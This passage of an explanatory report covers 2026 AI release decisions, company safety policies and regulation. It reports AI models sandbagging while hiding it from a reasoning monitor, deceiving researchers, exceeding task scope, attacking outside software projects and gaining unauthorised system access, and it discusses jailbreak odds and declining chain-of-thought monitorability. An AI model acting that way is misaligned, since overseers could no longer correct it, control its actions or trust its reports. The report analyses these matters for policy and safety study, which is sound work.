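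The first result means that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the hostile requests. This is not the failure rate for ordinary users, who rarely write such prompts. It is probably not the rate for attackers using the finished product either, because, according to the system card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and account checks that protect the public version. The fixed set of prompts came from AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly.

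However, an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59% after 10 attempts and 95% after 34. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 41%, it would pass 95% after six. On this simple model, the new training means an attacker needs several times as many attempts, but a persistent one would still be likely to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that works once may work every time. A user who sends 34 suspicious requests may also lose the account.

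The other safeguards therefore matter a great deal. If classifiers caught 95% of the requests that got past the model, about 0.4% of the hostile requests would succeed. But the same disguise might get past both the model and the classifiers, and if the classifiers caught only half of what the model missed, over 4% would succeed. A release decision needs a test of the whole system, and OpenAI ran several. Its own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

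Even so, these results do not show whether the model met an objective standard. Under the framework, OpenAI must set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figure for jailbreaks. Overall, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A refusal rate of 91.5% could meet that standard if the other protections were strong, and 99% could fail it if one universal jailbreak remained.

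### Short outside tests and a less transparent model

The outside tests of Astra's behaviour were more worrying than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs.

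Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes gave correct reasons. If it attacked only because the harm wasn't real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The same suspicion makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, it mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

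Developers can also check a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before answering. OpenAI disclosed that this check had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra listed the decline in monitorability, or how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, among the most important facts about the launch.

There were two main causes. The first was that Astra could do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take people about 4 minutes. The second was that Astra was much better at controlling what it did write. When OpenAI gave the models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of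 medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

A model with these abilities could fail a test on purpose and hide that it was doing so. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This threatens the release process, since a model that hides its abilities might get a lower rating than it deserves.

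The finding is limited because OpenAI had told Astra to cheat in that test, and found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. When the researchers ordered Astra to attack the decoy, monitors that also saw its actions caught every attack. Deliberately wrong test answers are harder to recognise from actions alone because they look like honest mistakes.

OpenAI decided to release Astra because the model respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, and it extended its internal monitoring to the public product. This argument is reasonable, but its two parts depend on each other, because developers need good monitoring partly to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that good behaviour carries over to other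 situations. It did not specify the limit in that statement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

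Most details come from the Wall Street Journal. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised the newspaper's report that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human assistance, which made these faults more dangerous. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited the New York Times for the same basic explanation, that the model did not meet safety standards.

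Deception is not one of the framework's three areas, so a model can deceive people without crossing a threshold. But deception still matters for the safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI needed evidence that the model would not misuse that ability on its own initiative. Deceiving researchers is evidence that it might, and OpenAI had just found that its monitors were becoming less dependable. The framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final say over releases, though the reports describe the cancellation only as the company's decision.

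### A test that the company sets and grades

The two Astra decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's criteria can affect a release. In 2024 the company fitted GPT-4o's tests to a fixed launch date. In 2026 it interrupted training at considerable cost, and then gave up a planned launch because of how the model behaved. It also published unflattering results about the model it did release.

However, OpenAI gave up less by the cancellation than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 25 days, and the company had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so customers already had a very capable product. More was at stake with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released it 27 days after its first public warning. The earliest pause also followed a real breach, so the written criteria were not the only reason for the slowdown.

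*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had left the required level of assurance vague. The post also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities. The second criticism proved correct, since OpenAI had to develop much of that response in August 2026. The first still applies because OpenAI chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing, appoints the advisers and can rewrite the rules.

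OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the UK institute had seen it exceed its authorised task in 12% of runs on one test. It then rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for acting beyond its authorised tasks. The second model may have been far worse, and OpenAI may have set the right threshold, but outsiders cannot tell what that threshold was from "didn't quite meet the bar", which includes no measurement.

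OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned date. That month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A short delay could mean that the company had corrected the faults quickly or had become more willing to accept them. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests and a pass mark that OpenAI had set before running them.

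## Anthropic's safety policy, 2023–2026: a promise to pause and its withdrawal

OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Anthropic started with a stricter rule, promising in September 2023 to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it still delayed training its next model.

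### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind, according to METR. Like OpenAI's framework, it covered only catastrophic harm. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

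Each level had two sets of safeguards. Before training a model at a given level, Anthropic needed containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At level 3, for example, world-class experts had to try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model. If the company could not keep up with these requirements, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

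Dangerous abilities can appear partway through training, so Anthropic built a margin into its tests. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units, just before the warning point, would next be tested at 396, still well short of 600. After a warning, Anthropic had to pause training unless the next level's containment measures were ready. It could resume once they were, or once it had shown that the tests were too cautious and had written new ones.

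The policy gave Anthropic little scope to use competition as a reason for loosening its commitments. Anthropic measured a model's danger against search engines and textbooks and deliberately excluded other companies' models. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

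The promise to pause was never permanent, because Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. But the company told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

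### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead, and Anthropic publishes the reasoning |
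| Rivals' models | Do not count when Anthropic measures danger | Can help justify going ahead; if they play a major role, the board and the trust must approve |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic defines each new level before training models at the level below | Anthropic sets public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports | Test results, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

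The new version is better on disclosure. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but their review is compulsory only when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information. Anthropic defines these as models that could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

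Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, in which case it must match their precautions. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. The second promise does not apply if even one competitor with such a model fails to control catastrophic risk.

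### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for withdrawing the promise. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

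The ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping the pause, since Anthropic had already dealt with it by applying stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The difficulty of meeting the higher levels is a much better reason, because if no company can build the required safeguards alone, promising to wait for them means stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

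Anthropic's central argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely and was preparing for it.

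### Does a lone pause make things worse?

The argument depends heavily on how much a leading company influences its rivals, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and two rivals' models add 3 points each, for a total of 7. A pause removes Anthropic's point. If the rivals then become slightly less careful and add 3.2 points each, the total falls to 6.4. If they add 3.6 each, it rises to 7.2. The pause does harm only if it raises each rival's contribution by more than half a point.

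Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy influenced other companies and lawmakers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei calls the strategy of influencing competitors a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

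But a company may not need to be first to have this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can set an example from second place, and argues that Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI also pushes its rivals to go faster. The example Anthropic set in 2023 included the promise to pause, and rivals that copy its policies can also copy its withdrawal of that promise.

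The opposing argument is that a promise to pause matters only when a company's safeguards fall behind its models, which is more likely in a hard race. If the promise lapses because rivals are close, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement, as they would have without any promise. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

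Anthropic can fairly reply that a rule it would have rewritten in a crisis was not much of a constraint either, and that changing the policy before reaching the higher levels was more honest. With this reply, Anthropic would defend the timing of the change but also concede that the 2023 promise was weaker than it had sounded.

### How other companies treat rivals

METR completed its comparison of twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's revision. Eight of the policies, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting a model's development. METR compared nine common elements and did not count clauses that depend on competitors. At least two of the twelve companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now have such clauses. OpenAI's, which lets it reduce safeguards after a rival's release, predates Anthropic's revision.

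In METR's policy extracts, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Under these definitions, a competitor's new model does not make either company's model look less dangerous, but it can affect how OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the danger.

### August 2026: OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

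The first public test of the new policy came that August, when OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

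This does not show that Anthropic gave in to competition, because it argued that its safeguards were good enough, and if they were, the 2023 policy would also have allowed it to continue. But the episode does not fit well with Anthropic's warning in February that rivals would carry on while a careful developer stopped, since its closest rival slowed down first and Anthropic continued.

### "Not a safe AI company"

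On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center's announcement cited the February change to the policy and alleged that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

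Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on what a safe company would do. Some signatories, including Igor Babuschkin of xAI, run or helped found other AI companies.

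The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. "Quietly" is unfair, at least about the pause, because Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect and explained its reasons at length. The statement also compares Anthropic with its rivals less than its conclusion suggests. Its introduction describes the rivals as racing too, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

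Amodei had already answered many of these criticisms in October, in a long reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change of policy as necessary flexibility. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological safeguards, its support for California's AI safety law and the delay of Mythos. He also accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, such as its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions were costly but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

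In a 30 November essay, Amodei denied that racing to the top meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

Nate Soares, who signed the statement and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not persuaded by the general defence that a careful company may join a dangerous race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he argued that anyone who takes on such a task has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

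### The training delay of November 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make future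 models more capable.

Some coverage confused this with a delay in release. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks. The same article quotes Amodei on two other decisions, to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and to restrict its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. He did not say in that passage how long either would last.

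The two delays address different dangers. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse while the developer repairs the safeguards. Delaying pretraining does not change existing products, but it gives the company time to prepare security for a more dangerous model's weights before they exist. The 2023 policy had separated containment from deployment for the same reason. Starting late might not delay the release, however. If Anthropic kept its original release date, the six weeks would have to come out of training, fine-tuning or testing, which could leave less time for the checks that companies in this report have cut short.

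The delay is evidence against the strongest claims on both sides. Critics who expected Anthropic never to let safety interfere with its business have to explain why it gave up six weeks, which would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic acted without an agreement from its rivals, so a unilateral delay was evidently possible. The delay is still a much smaller step than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which had no time limit and was to last until specified safeguards were ready. Anthropic chose the new standard itself and has not published it in measurable form. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

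Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Johnson reported that, among legal ways to slow development, he prefers a rule that would stop companies from training or deploying new models until they had developed matching safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise on its own in 2023. Its main reason for abandoning that promise would largely disappear if a government imposed the rule on every developer.

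## Laws that require checks before release: the European Union, California, New York and China

European Union law comes closest to the rule Amodei prefers, though it lets each company judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. California and New York mainly require companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risks. In China, a company must assess its chatbot and file with the government before opening it to the public. The assessment includes numerical pass marks for the chatbot's answers.

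| | Who it covers | What must exist before release | Who reads it | Power to stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A risk assessment and, under the code of practice, a Model Report | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
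| California | Developers of frontier models, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and a transparency report | The public | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
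| China | Providers of public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and a completed filing | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, by refusing the filing | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

### The European Union: a report to the regulator

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

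The Act gives little detail about how to do this. Independent experts supplied more in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, though signing alone does not prove compliance.

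Under the code, a company may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a margin for error in case its tests underestimate the model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company sets the risk levels itself, much as OpenAI does under its own framework, but it must justify them to a regulator.

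The company does so in a Model Report, which it should send to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the market. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail and how it decided to go ahead. It also supplies the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the system prompt, and a description of the resources its testers had. Such a report on GPT-4o or o3 could have given a regulator much of the information that reporters had to piece together from anonymous employees.

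Unusually, the code suggests how long testing should take. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods, and the same advice applies to outside evaluators. A company must involve outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI also used other outside testers and could argue that together they had enough time.

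A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. But it must send an interim version without delay. This version can leave out much of the detail, but it must explain why the company considers the model safe enough to go ahead.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information. Google's 22 days of public silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro would not necessarily have broken the code if the AI Office had received a report at launch.

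If a company plans to change an existing model in a way that would materially undermine its safety argument, the code also requires it to finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the new version. After release, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must report it within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A company could therefore have to report the death of a user who had confided in its chatbot, even though emotional dependence is not one of the four compulsory risks.

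CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement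 began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carried systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned security, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies.

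The Commission soon mentioned stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can use this power against a model that is already on the market or about to reach it, but a company does not need permission before it launches.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered two incidents from that summer: an OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had questioned both companies after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the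 Act applied. It may not cover the OpenAI model, which was unreleased, because it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. The code also covers how companies manage risks during development, but it cannot extend the Act's scope.

The Commission was still asking questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had disclosed about Astra.

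So far the Act has led companies to disclose information they might otherwise have kept private. It is not yet clear whether the Commission would keep a popular chatbot out of Europe.

### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Its most extensive duties apply to those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

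A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, so most leading developers already had a suitable format.

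Companies must normally report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which matters because employees are often the first to know that a company has cut a test short.

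California's SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model. Brookings describes it as a choice of transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. But the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer omits a required report, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. A developer could therefore face a fine for breaking a safety policy that was once voluntary, if the policy's commitments are specific enough to establish a violation.

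SB 53 covers only extreme harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the main thresholds as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It would be hard to argue that the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 met this definition. Grok's sexualised images harmed far more than 50 people, but the law applies to particular dangers, such as help with weapons, crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, and a model escaping its developer's control.

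How strict the law will be in practice depends partly on decisions California is still making. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists some of them: which companies to include, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. As the title suggests, the state intends to trust companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and to give public bodies the means to check what they say.

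### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53.

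The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework and report on new models when they release them, as in California, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

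The prohibition would have let New York argue in court that a company should not have released a model at all. But "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and a judge would have had to apply it even though AI developers disagree about how to measure danger. The amended law sets clearer and less demanding requirements for companies.

Ziosi notes that SB 53 also inspired similar rules in Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the Illinois measure, S.B. 315, among several state efforts that point to a growing consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation. Because companies rarely want to prepare a different model for each state, the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, which could let California, New York and Illinois set the rules for much of the country.

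### China: question banks and pass marks

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing from any public AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) supports that process and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they review a filing.

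The standard lists 31 types of risk. Some would be familiar to safety teams in other countries, such as endangering a person's physical or mental health, violating privacy or using someone's likeness without permission. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". The list does not name biological weapons or loss of control over a model, which are central to the European and Californian rules.

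A company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every question on a sensitive subject.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
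|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| The same, checked by keywords or classifiers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

The standard's main text requires the 90% mark, while the marks for refusals and the sample sizes appear in an appendix of reference methods. The standard defines the model's answers as its original output before any filtering, so a company cannot rely on filters to make a badly trained model pass. The company must also screen what users write, employ people to monitor the service, and repeat its internal assessment after important updates to the model.

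Sampling error is a small problem. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true score was 88% would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90%. The choice of questions matters more. The appendix suggests a minimum of 20 questions on endangering someone's health, which would be 1% of a bank of 2,000. A chatbot could answer all 20 dangerously and still score 99% overall if it handled everything else well.

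The filing adds a government check to the company's own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were themselves putting questions to models, and that one company failed at first, without learning exactly why, and took months to pass. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, so the process has not kept chatbots off the market in general. But a company whose launch depends on officials cannot promise a release date as confidently as OpenAI or Google can.

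CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China document, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. Companies that must meet the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

### One week of tests, and a report three months later

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, which has signed the European code, launches a very capable chatbot in all these places on 1 March 2027. Its staff spent five working days testing the model for dangerous abilities, and it publishes its first safety report on 1 June. GPT-4o had a similar timetable in 2024, before the European and American duties applied.

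| | One week of tests | First report after three months |
|---|---|---|
| European code | Probably too short, unless the company can justify it | A breach if the AI Office also had to wait |
| California | Lawful, unless the company's framework promised more | A breach |
| New York | Lawful on the same condition | A breach |
| China | Lawful if the chatbot passed | Lawful if the company had completed its filing before the launch |

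The five-day test is a quarter as long as the example in the European code. Because that period is only an example, the company could defend a shorter test, perhaps by showing that it had thoroughly assessed a nearly identical model a month earlier. If the AI Office received the full report on 1 March, the code might not require the company to publish anything. If the AI Office did not receive the report until June, it would be about 65 working days late, and the longest permitted delay is 15. The company would then have to show that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way.

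In California and New York, the company breaks the law by reporting late, however good its tests were. The short tests are harder to challenge. California could fine the company for stopping after one week if it had promised four weeks of testing in its framework, but if it had promised only "appropriate" testing, the state would have to prove that a week was inappropriate.

China's standard sets no minimum testing period. A program can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, although people need longer to check the answers. The company must tell users about the service's limitations, but the standard does not require it to publish a report on its tests. Perfect test scores would not excuse a company that released its chatbot before completing the filing.

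### Describing a test and setting a standard for it

A company can obey the American laws by running a weak test and describing it accurately. EU law requires more, including state-of-the-art methods, but still relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding European duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

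Defenders of disclosure can reply that it lets regulators punish false claims. A regulator has little to disprove when a company publishes nothing, but if the company reports four weeks of tests after running only one week, an employee can contradict it. Published results can also become evidence in other cases, as when the Raine family's lawyers used OpenAI's published scores against the company.

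Governments also have a good reason not to fix the tests in law too early. Ziosi warns that they may entrench ineffective rules if they act before they understand the risks, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. China's standard shows the danger of a fixed test. It suggests that companies use their bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, so a model can learn to handle those questions without becoming much safer on others. Monthly updates to the question banks reduce this problem but do not remove it.

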